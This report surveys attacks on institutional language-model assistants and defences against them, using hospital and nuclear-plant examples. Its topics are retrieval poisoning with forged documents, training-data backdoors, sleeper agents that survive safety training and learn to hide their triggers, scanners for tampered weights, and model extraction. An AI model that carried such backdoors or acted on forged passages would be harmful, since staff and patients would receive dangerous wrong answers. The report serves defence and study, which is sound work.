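Some false texts reach the top results because an attacker has tuned them to rank highly, as Chang's team did. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes two defences that check for signs of this tuning during the search.

RAGPart splits each document into fragments and computes an embedding for each one. It averages these embeddings in different combinations, runs a search with each set of averages, and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. A tuned phrase in one fragment has less influence on an average than on the embedding of the whole document. RAGMask takes each document the search has returned, hides a short stretch of text at a time, and measures how much the document's score falls. If the score falls sharply, RAGMask removes the hidden words and ranks the document again.

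RAGPart and RAGMask both reduced attack success across two collections, four kinds of attack and four search models. RAGPart stopped slightly more attacks, but RAGMask did less harm to ordinary searches.

If RAGPart uses five fragments and combines them three at a time, it needs ten averaged embeddings per document, so an index of ten million embeddings would grow to 100 million. RAGMask leaves the index unchanged but runs the embedding model many times for each question. Both should need less computation than defences that run the main language model several times.

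Neither can stop a false statement that ranks well simply because it answers the question. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. The forged report on seal intervals would get through for the same reason.

Filters that check for odd wording have the same weakness. A common measure is perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. In the RAGPart tests, genuine documents scored 143 on average, while false ones in fluent English scored between 53 and 119 and so looked more normal. In RSB, a perplexity filter reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62% to 60%.

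### Answering from each passage and voting

In 2024, Chong Xiang and colleagues introduced RobustRAG, which limits how much any one retrieved passage can affect the answer. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and software then combines the answers. This method can guarantee mathematically that a small number of false passages won't change the result, as long as enough of the others support the correct answer.

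Suppose the search returns five passages about the pump seal, and a simple majority decides.

| False passages ("36 months") | Correct passages ("18 months") | Passages with no answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 18 months wins |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 18 months wins |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 36 months wins |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 36 months wins |

The correct answer wins only if more passages support it than support the false one, so passages that don't answer the question don't help. One false passage therefore loses to four correct ones, but three false passages beat two correct ones. The last two rows are probably the most realistic for a plant that keeps a single current procedure, where one forged report can force a tie and two can make the false answer win.

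In RSB, RobustRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 31%. The share of correct answers rose from 27% to 43%, which is still poor. With TrustRAG, another defence, the attack succeeded 5% of the time and 68% of answers were correct. TrustRAG groups similar passages and has the model compare doubtful ones with what it learned in training. Models learn far more in training about the subjects of Natural Questions than about one plant's pumps, so TrustRAG might do worse at a plant.

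Voting is also slow, because the model has to run once for each passage. It works poorly when the answer is spread over several documents, as when an engineer can explain a fault only by combining a maintenance log with a drawing.

### Looking for passages that agree too closely

An attacker can beat a vote by planting several passages that support each other, but passages written for the same purpose tend to resemble one another. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses that resemblance to detect them. It fetches ten passages instead of five, drops near-identical copies, and groups the rest by embedding similarity. It then removes the most suspicious group of three or more, treating groups as more suspicious if they are large, tightly packed and close to the question. This requires no extra runs of the language model.

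ReliabilityRAG is a defence that tries to judge how reliable the retrieved passages are. The table compares it with other defences against the PoisonedRAG attack, which planted three or five false passages. The figures are the attack's success rates against each defence, averaged over three question sets.

| Defence | Llama 2 13B, three false passages | Llama 2 13B, five | GPT-4o, three | GPT-4o, five |
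|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 81% | 25% | 31% |
| RobustRAG | 28% | 70% | 27% | 33% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 15% | 40% | 17% | 41% |
| GuardRAG | 6% | 5% | 6% | 3% |

RobustRAG worked fairly well on the older Llama model until the number of false passages rose from three to five, as the voting example would suggest. It made no real difference with GPT-4o. GuardRAG did best by a wide margin, but its developers ran the comparison.

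Jiao's team then tested an attacker who knew how GuardRAG worked and could use its feedback to choose less similar passages. This attack succeeded 23% of the time, far below the 77% without a defence but almost four times the rate for the ordinary attack on the same question set and model.

GuardRAG has two serious weaknesses for specialised collections. It never removes a group of fewer than three passages, so a single forged report gets through. It can also mistake genuine passages that agree with each other for an attack. When the researchers added reworded versions of correct passages to a clean collection, GuardRAG removed more than a third of the genuine passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Adding exact copies caused no such loss. A plant's files are full of passages that describe the same task in slightly different words, so a plant would need to test GuardRAG on its own documents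 before relying on it.

### Removing one passage at a time

RAGuard tests each retrieved passage's influence by having the model answer once with all the passages and then once more for each passage, with that passage left out. It treats a passage as suspicious if removing it changes the answer a lot or makes the model more certain, and it drops the most suspicious one. With five passages, this takes six runs of the model instead of one.

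With this check, measured attack success fell to zero in every configuration Kumar and colleagues tested. However, their attacks had succeeded at most 10% of the time on the embedding searches without it, and they did not test PoisonedRAG. They also explain that the check can fail when two false passages agree, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither looks suspicious. It can also discard a genuine passage if no other passage contains the answer, which would often happen in a plant with one current procedure.

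### Combining defences

Using voting and GuardRAG together seems sensible, because voting can handle one or two false passages if there are enough correct ones, and GuardRAG can handle larger groups. But adding a defence can also make an assistant worse. The building-regulations thesis tested its manifest together with a check that withheld any answer the cited passages did not clearly support. The assistant answered 86% of the attacked questions correctly with the manifest alone, but only 19% with the check added, because it then refused most of them.

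With both defences running, the attack success rate was zero, but the answer check cut accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to between 15% and 32%, depending on what else was running. A hospital that looked only at attack success would choose the combination despite this loss of accuracy. A supplier that reports a low attack success rate should also report how many questions the assistant refused and how many it answered correctly.

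Solanki's team had more success with a filter that uses the three categories in its small rule base. Each genuine rule belongs to one category, while the planted rules resembled all three about equally. The filter caught all 24 planted rules, removed no genuine ones and added about seven milliseconds per mission. Nobody has tested it against an attacker who writes a false rule to fit a single category. The method also needs a collection with clear categories, which a set of plant procedures might have but a patient's record probably wouldn't.

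### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If an engineer notices that the assistant has wrongly given 36 months for the pump seal, staff need to find out which document caused the mistake and who else received the same answer. To make this possible, the assistant must store, for every answer, the passages in its context, the version of each document and the date it entered the corpus. The cited sources are not enough, because the model may cite a genuine procedure after taking the number from somewhere else. In the building-regulations thesis, the assistant failed to name the correct governing document on both questions that asked for it, even without an attack.

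Searching the stored passages for the wrong interval would probably lead to the forged report. When the cause is less obvious, plant staff can have the model answer the question again with each passage removed in turn, as RAGuard does. Six runs of the model may be too slow for every question, but they are little work when investigating one serious mistake. If several false passages agree, the investigator has to remove them in groups.

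RAGForensics, a system from 2025, automates part of this work. According to Solanki and colleagues, it searches repeatedly for the poisoned texts behind an attack that somebody has already detected. It therefore can't help if nobody questions a false answer.

Once the plant has found the forged report, it can remove the report from the index, along with any summaries or stored answers that software made from it. It should also check everything else from the same sender. The plant can then use the log to find and warn employees who received answers that drew on the report, and it can inspect any pump whose seal has gone more than 18 months without replacement.

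## Corrupted training data and tampered base models

A hospital can delete a forged document from its search index, but false text that a model learned in training stays in its weights.

Corruption can enter a model through the public data behind the base model, the institution's own fine-tuning data, or the downloaded weights. An attacker can put false text on websites that a developer later collects for training. A contractor can slip false reports into a plant's fine-tuning data. Someone can alter a finished model and offer it for download. An institution directly controls only its fine-tuning data. It can test downloaded weights but can't read them as text, and it seldom sees the public data.

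Some corruption affects every answer on a subject, whereas a backdoor is behaviour deliberately planted during training that appears only when a trigger, such as a certain phrase, is present. Backdoors are harder to find because the model behaves normally in every test that lacks the trigger.

### Medical misinformation in public data

Developers first train a base model on a huge collection of general text, a stage called pretraining. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a pretraining dataset. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models still scored as well as clean ones on public medical benchmarks.

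The models were small, with 1.3 billion or 4 billion parameters (individual weights). The larger ones trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so 0.001% of that is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 false articles averaging 600 tokens each. According to Alber and colleagues, this was the smallest amount that significantly raised the rate of harmful answers.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review by Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), puts that rise at 4.8% but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. It also reports that about 27% of the medical concepts in the Pile came from unmoderated web sources.

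Alber's team also tried three common remedies on corrupted models. They told a model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant research abstracts through RAG, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harm. The RAG result is weak evidence against using RAG in a hospital, because the test retrieved only nine different abstracts and the models had not been trained to follow instructions or use retrieved text.

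### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Because benchmarks did not detect the corruption, the team built a check on the model's answers. The check uses a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact consists of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". Software compiled the graph's 416,302 facts from medical literature.

To check an answer, GPT-4 first breaks its medical claims into the same three-part form. An embedding model then finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma". Finally, software looks for each claim in the graph and marks it as potentially harmful if it isn't there. A separate rule handles negative statements, because the embedding model tended to match "does not treat" to "may treat".

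The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, a figure known as its recall. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that were really harmful, was 80.3%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857

The check's F1 was 85.7%, but its overall accuracy was lower, at 78.1%. Together, these figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only 1% of a hospital assistant's answers were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 60 would be real. The rates might be better on a hospital's own answers, but someone would have to measure them first.

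Most of the mistakes probably come from turning prose into three-part claims. When the team tested the matching step alone, on facts taken directly from the graph and scrambled versions of them, F1 rose to 99.3%. GPT-4 ran on OpenAI's servers, so a hospital that keeps patient data on-premises would have to replace it with a local model, which might be worse at turning prose into claims.

The check covers only the kinds of claim that the graph contains. The graph's relations include "may treat", "may cause" and "contraindication", so the check can reject a drug for the wrong disease but would probably miss a tenfold overdose of the right one. It can't verify statements about a particular patient. It also can't detect that an answer leaves out a vital warning, because an omission isn't a false claim. It flags correct statements about a new drug until the graph includes that drug. A nuclear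 plant would have to build a graph of its own equipment before it could use the method.

### A fixed number of documents

Alber's team measured the false text as a share of the training data. If that share determines whether an attack works, larger models should be harder to corrupt, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data.

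The main backdoor was meant to make the model write random text when a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. It worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For models trained on the standard amount of data for their size, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest and 0.00016% for the largest.

Gibberish is easy to measure, but a nurse would notice it immediately. A backdoor that produces it could disrupt a hospital's work without persuading anyone to give a wrong dose. The experiment is good evidence that a small, roughly fixed number of documents can teach a model a simple association, but it doesn't show how many it would take to teach a model a believable but false medical claim.

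The researchers also planted a backdoor that made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. The researchers did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a base model into a useful assistant.

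#### The fine-tuning experiments

Souly's team also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to what a hospital might do itself. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and barely changed when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service.

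Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as models fine-tuned on clean data. An institution therefore can't rely on a lot of good data to dilute a few bad examples, or on a normal safety test to reveal them.

#### What 250 documents would be at the plant

The invented plant has a million documents, so 250 of them would be

250 / 1,000,000 = 0.00025 = 0.025%

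This calculation does not predict how many documents an attacker would need there. The million documents are the retrieval corpus, and the model never trains on them. Forged documents in that corpus poison retrieval, and a single one may be enough.

The plant's fine-tuning set has 20,000 reports, so 250 false ones would make up 1.25% of it. That percentage doesn't predict how many an attacker would need, because the figure of 250 comes from pretraining new models to produce gibberish, while the plant is adjusting a finished model and its attacker would presumably want a plausible wrong answer. Souly's results also suggest that the number of false reports matters rather than their percentage, so a set of 20,000 reports would be no safer than a set of 2,000 with the same number of false ones.

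### Fine-tuning a medical model on harmful answers

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, planted potentially harmful medical advice in fine-tuning data. They took 1,200 discharge notes from an American intensive-care database, using 1,000 for fine-tuning and 200 for testing. The corrupted answers advised against a Covid-19 vaccine, recommended a dangerous pair of drugs, or recommended unnecessary scans. The vaccine and scan answers also included a short medical reason.

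The table shows how often the models made each recommendation on the test notes after clean and corrupted fine-tuning. PMC-Llama had earlier medical training.

| Model | Vaccine, clean | Vaccine, corrupted | Dangerous drugs, clean | Dangerous drugs, corrupted | CT scan, clean | CT scan, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 77.1% | 58.2% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.4% | 0.5% | 60.2% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
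| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 94.5% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 88.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 74.1% | 62.7% | 86.6% |

The newer Llama model was no safer than its predecessors. Yang and colleagues also found corrupted answers that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. A model can write a fluent justification for such advice, so a reader without the right expertise may not spot the mistake.

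These models needed far more corrupted data than Souly's. The effect grew as the team raised the share of corrupted examples, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at about 75%. A likely reason is that the attack had no trigger. Clean and corrupted examples gave opposite advice for the same kinds of patient, so each clean example worked against the attack. With a trigger, the model can learn both behaviours without conflict.

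An attacker would struggle to replace most of a hospital's training data unnoticed, and the percentages in the table are of little use for predicting the effect of a few false records. They are more relevant to a hospital that downloads a fine-tuned medical model from a stranger, because the stranger can choose every training example.

Ordinary medical exams again showed little sign of the corruption. The team compared clean and corrupted versions of GPT-4o on three standard question sets. The version that ordered unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three. The version that recommended dangerous drugs had the largest drop, 6.5 percentage points on one set. A hospital without the clean counterpart could not tell that the score had dropped.

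### Whether later training removes a backdoor

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but this may not remove a backdoor an attacker has planted. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built models with backdoors, which they called sleeper agents, and found that the backdoors survived standard safety training. One form of this training, which used examples designed to provoke bad behaviour, could teach a model to hide its trigger better.

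Those researchers had planted their backdoors after pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted theirs in the pretraining data, then used only clean data for the full training that turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

With 0.1% of its pretraining data poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, still produced the harmful command for 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. After pretraining, poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

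A poisoned share of 0.1% meant about half a million documents. With only 2,500, the weaker trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, although this result comes from a single training run. That is still ten times Souly's figure of 250 documents, and the effect was much weaker than Souly's gibberish. This suggests that it takes more poisoned documents to produce a harmful action that survives later training than to produce gibberish measured straight after pretraining.

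Hu's backdoors grew stronger as the models got larger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite for a planted general preference for one named thing over another. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the preference, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Later training seldom includes a backdoor's trigger, so it may override a general bias more easily than a backdoor. Both studies tested only models far smaller than those hospitals now run.

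Defenders have also made progress since 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple detectors that use a model's internal activity to predict when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Without being given the trigger, they scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. The paper also describes a specialised kind of training that removes backdoors better than standard safety training. Both results come from models in which researchers had planted the backdoors themselves.

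Backdoor removal can also be incomplete. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after a clean-up, an agent may stop taking the harmful action but still recognise the trigger. If a supplier claims to have cleaned a model, a hospital should therefore be cautious about a test that checks only whether the harmful action has stopped.

### Where the data and files came from

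An institution that does its own fine-tuning can record who wrote each example and who checked it. The plant could train only on incident reports that its own engineers had approved, and leave contractors' reports in the search index, where it can remove them. It should also keep the original base model and the exact training set, so that if somebody later finds false reports, it can take them out and repeat the fine-tuning from the start.

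Nobody can thoroughly check the public data used to train a base model. Hu and colleagues point out that a developer's filter would need to catch nearly every poisoned document, because so few are needed to corrupt a model, and that poisoned text can look like ordinary prose. A hospital can prefer developers who explain where their data came from, but it has to trust the explanation.

#### Checking the files

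Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes between malicious code in a model's files and malicious behaviour in its weights. Malicious code can run as soon as somebody loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners can look for it, and a hospital should scan the files on an isolated machine before moving them to the server. These scanners can't find a backdoor in the weights, which are only numbers.

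A hospital can use a hash to confirm that the model file it downloaded is identical to the one the developer published. This protects against a tampered copy from another site, provided the hospital gets the correct hash from the developer through a separate, trusted channel. It does not help if the developer's own model is corrupt.

A tampered copy of a model may still work well in most respects. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a way to insert false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The paper reports tests on 1,025 false facts, and the altered model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that only tried out such a model for a few days would probably find nothing wrong, but comparing the model's hash with the original's would reveal the change at once.

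### Scanning for backdoors

Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It gets the model to reproduce some of its training text, then picks out recurring fragments and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to dominate the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the text) and make its output unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor.

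In tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that triggered a fixed response, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. That is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. Microsoft says the method works less well when the planted behaviour varies, as with insecure code, and recommends it as one defence among several. Saint-Luc's model has 235 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the largest model tested.

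The scanner may also fail if a model hasn't memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak signs of memorisation.

Other scanners search a model's weights for traces of a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the model. It did so in 0 of 16 cases when the attacker knew the method and adapted to it.

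*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that correctly labelled four of five backdoored models and called the fifth suspicious. It also called all 17 clean models suspicious. With so many false alarms, a "suspicious" verdict would not help a hospital tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

### Comparison with a clean model

If a supplier fine-tunes a base model that the hospital already trusts, the hospital can examine how the weights changed. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a script that summarises this change as a one-page list of the tokens it affects most. A language model then compares the page with a short description of what the supplier was supposed to change. In the test, the backdoor made the fine-tuned model write code that contacted the wrong server.

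This method flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. When the description listed the change of server as intentional, the method flagged only one of the 47. This is an advantage over scanners that don't take the model's purpose into account, since a supplier may have good reasons for an unusual change.

However, it missed all 48 backdoors in small add-on adapters and all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the server's name. Another method did better. It ran both models on six ordinary tasks and compared which tokens each favoured, flagging 46 of the 47 full models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The tasks did not need to contain the trigger, because the backdoor slightly shifted which tokens the model favoured even without it.

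These models were very small, mostly with 270 million parameters, and Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew about the check. Still, comparing outputs takes little compute, and the plant could do it after each round of its own fine-tuning. It wouldn't detect a backdoor already present in the base model, because both versions would have it.

A hospital that doubts the base model itself needs a different comparison. Haselhorst and colleagues train another public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. They then give both models thousands of new prompts and look for the ones on which the two differ most.

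The method produces a list of suspicious subjects that a person has to read. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant subjects came first, the top ten scored between 0.30 and 0.80 for eight backdoored models, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order. The method didn't need the exact trigger because related prompts also stood out. An attacker who tried to suppress these differences also weakened the backdoor.

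It also detected political censorship in Qwen2.5, an older model related to the one at Saint-Luc. A large difference can therefore result from a developer's deliberate choice or an accident of training, so a hospital would need to investigate before accusing anyone of tampering.

#### Rewording the question

Yang's team also tried a comparison that needs no second copy of the model. They had GPT-4o reword each prompt and checked whether the bad advice persisted. Rewording lowered the attack success rate by 43% on average for the corrupted GPT-4o and by 17% for Llama 3.3. When the attacker had included reworded prompts in the training data, the reduction shrank to 10% for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama. Checking whether the answer changes can give a useful warning, but it can miss bad advice that persists after rewording.

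### Tests on local cases

General exams did not reveal the corruption in Yang's study, but tests on relevant patients made it obvious. A hospital can therefore test for corruption with a private set of cases whose answers its own specialists have agreed on, running them before it installs a model and after every update. For example, given 20 patients who should have the vaccine, a clean GPT-4o would recommend it for about 20 and the corrupted version for about four.

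The hospital also needs to run the same cases on the original base model, because a low rate of recommending the vaccine may, on its own, just mean that the model is bad at the task. In Yang's tests, the original GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient, while the original Llama 2 70B recommended it for only 8%.

Local tests are much weaker against backdoors. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary question in 10,000, a test of 200 random questions has only about a 2% chance of including it. Over Saint-Luc's 14,910 conversations, with one question each, the chance of the trigger appearing at least once would be about 77%. An attacker can also choose a trigger that staff would never type by accident, which random testing is very unlikely to find.

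For this reason, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting and checking what a model does in use. Whatever the trigger is, a harmful command must still run, so software can block it or ask a person to approve it. The command they planted fetched a program from the internet, so it would fail on a server with no outside connection. But a backdoor that changes an interval from 18 months to 36 in an answer about a pump seal runs no command, and an engineer would discover the error only by checking the approved procedure.

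## Copying or stealing the model

An intruder who can tamper with a model's files can also copy them. Someone who can only ask the model questions can still train an imitation on its answers, or occasionally work out some of its weights. People call all of these attacks stealing the model, but they require very different access and produce very different copies.

| Event | Access needed | What the attacker gets | How close the copy is |
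|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering parameters through queries | An account, and for language models more than the text of the answers | All of a very simple model, or one layer of a commercial language model | Close, for the part recovered |
| Training an imitation | An account and typically thousands of questions | A different model that answers in a similar way | Partial, and uneven between tasks |
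| Taking the weight files | The server's files or memory, or a backup | The model itself | Identical |

Researchers use the term model extraction for copying through queries, whether the attacker ends up with real parameters or an imitation.

### Working out weights from answers

According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Florian Tramèr and colleagues were the first to define the general problem of model copying, in 2016. They showed that a moderate number of queries was enough to copy simple models, such as linear models, decision trees and small neural networks, with high fidelity.

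A linear model is the easiest to copy. Suppose a hospital's online calculator gives a risk score and keeps the numbers a, b and c secret:

score = a × age + b × blood pressure + c

Suppose a model calculates a patient's score as a × age + b × blood pressure + c, and an attacker knows the formula but not the values of a, b and c. A patient aged 50 with a blood pressure of 120 scores 120. Raising only the age to 51 gives 122, so a is 2. Raising only the blood pressure to 121 gives 121, so b is 1. The attacker can then calculate that c is −100, which reveals the whole model after three queries. A linear model with n weights and a constant requires n + 1 queries.

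Users of a large language model normally see only the text it produces, but some commercial services also gave customers numerical information about token probabilities. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this information to recover one layer of commercial language models. The attack leaked secret parameters but did not copy the product, because a large language model has billions of weights spread over many layers, and a single layer cannot run as a model by itself.

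An institution that downloaded its base model has little to fear from this attack, because anyone can download nearly all the same weights.

### Training an imitation

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) sets out how imitation works. The attacker sends N questions, records the answers, and trains another model to reproduce them. For models that write text, the training usually reduces this quantity:

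loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here P(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the imitation gives the original's answer yᵢ to question xᵢ. The loss covers only the questions the attacker asked, so the imitation may answer other questions quite differently.

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) imitated the medical model Meditron-7B. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical collections and trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 25,000 of the answers, for about $12. They report that the imitation closely matched Meditron on ordinary medical questions.

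The imitation was much less safe, though. It gave unsafe replies to 86% of the researchers' harmful requests, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for Llama 3 before the training. Their handwritten test set has 50 prompts, so these figures probably represent 43, 33 and 23 unsafe replies.

Meditron was already unsafe in two thirds of cases, so the copy could learn little caution from it. Llama 3 became less safe than its untuned version after training on harmless medical answers, which is more worrying. Jahan and Sun cite earlier findings that small updates to a model can disrupt its refusals, so some of the damage may come from fine-tuning in general and not from copying.

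The experiment also doesn't show the theft of anything secret, since anyone can download Meditron. Llama 3 is newer than the model that Meditron is based on, so the imitation may have had some of its medical ability from the start.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of making an imitation of a language model. Each trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers to 1,000 questions. The imitations averaged 55.8% to 61.1% on six general tests. The results show that an imitation can solve many of the same problems as the original without writing like it. One imitation scored 61.05% on the tests but came last on similarity to the original's wording, with 0.073 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The imitation with the most similar wording scored 0.349 on that scale and averaged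 59.1% on the tests.

The main comparison gives no scores for the small model before training, so it doesn't show how much of the imitations' ability came from the larger one. Asking more questions did not always improve accuracy. When the team went from 100 questions to 10,000 with four of the methods, accuracy rose slightly for one, hardly changed for another and fell for the other two. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes copying through queries as effective but says it requires many queries. The benchmark suggests that the choice of questions and the training method matter too.

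An attacker may also want an imitation of the model to practise on. In 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute for an image classifier on the classifier's answers, then used it to design inputs that also misled the original. Someone planning to hide instructions in a hospital's documents has little need for a substitute if they can practise on the public model that the hospital's assistant is built on.

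### Copying from commercial services

The largest known cases of imitation involve commercial services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently aimed at reproducing the reasoning of Google's Gemini in languages other than English. Google recognised the campaign while it was under way. During 2025, Google saw many attempts by private companies and researchers to copy its models, but no direct attacks on its frontier models by the government-backed groups it tracks.

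Anthropic has reported much larger campaigns. The February figures in the table come from its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and the rest from its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026). Training one model on another's answers is usually called distillation, and developers also do it legitimately with their own models.

| Company | When | Exchanges with Claude |
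|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
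| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so outside support for its account matters. In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), which names six companies, five of which are in the table. Some of its details look wrong. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

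The table counts the answers collected but does not measure how much the copiers' models improved. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, models improved significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says its safeguards do not carry over to the copies, which is consistent with the results of Jahan and Sun's much smaller experiment.

A more immediate concern for hospitals is Anthropic's finding, in the September report, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling the customers. Some of those requests contained confidential company data. A hospital that sends questions to a cloud service may not know which company's model answers them. Bonn and Hokkaido avoided this risk by running DeepSeek and Kimi models on their own servers.

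### What an internal assistant has to lose

Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that custom models are also potential targets, and gives the example of a competitor imitating a model tuned for financial analysis. How much this applies to a hospital or nuclear plant depends on what the institution has added to the base model.

If a hospital runs a downloaded model unmodified, a copy of the model is worth nothing to a thief. The valuable part is the retrieval corpus. If the hospital has fine-tuned the model, the changes to the weights are also valuable, because they add skill and may contain confidential text the model memorised.

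Training another model to imitate a specialised assistant's answers is a poor way to copy its skills. Someone who wants to copy a hypothetical plant's assistant for its skill at analysing incidents has to ask enough questions to bring that skill out, and the answers will mix it with general knowledge that the public base model already has. Because the assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), its answers also contain material from the plant's documents. An employee who collects the answers to train an imitation is therefore also collecting confidential material, which would probably concern the plant's operators more than the imitation.

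The number of questions makes this kind of copying easy to notice. Jahan and Sun's 48,000 questions are more than three times the 14,910 conversations that all of Saint-Luc's users had in about six months. The benchmark's 1,000 questions would be much easier to hide, but it is unclear how much an imitation gains from so few.

A shared service such as NIVA is more exposed than a single plant's server, because many companies have log-ins and no single employer knows all the users. In this respect it is closer to the commercial services that Google and Anthropic run.

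### Taking the weight files

An intruder or insider with access to the server can copy the weights without querying the model. They can often also copy the documents, search index and chat logs from the same machine or network. The plant can't revoke stolen weights as it can a stolen password, so the thief can search their exact copy of the model for memorised text, or test hostile documents on it, for as long as they like.

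#### Weaknesses in the serving software

A language model runs inside serving software, which loads the weights into memory and handles questions and answers. Moia and colleagues note that researchers keep disclosing flaws in the software developers use to build and run language models, giving four examples from 2024. The most serious kind of flaw lets an outsider run commands on the server. Since the serving software must be able to read the weights, commands that run with its permissions can usually read them too.

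Isolation makes such a flaw harder to reach but can also delay the repair. A server with no internet connection can't download an update, so somebody has to bring it in, and a plant may want to test the update before installing it.

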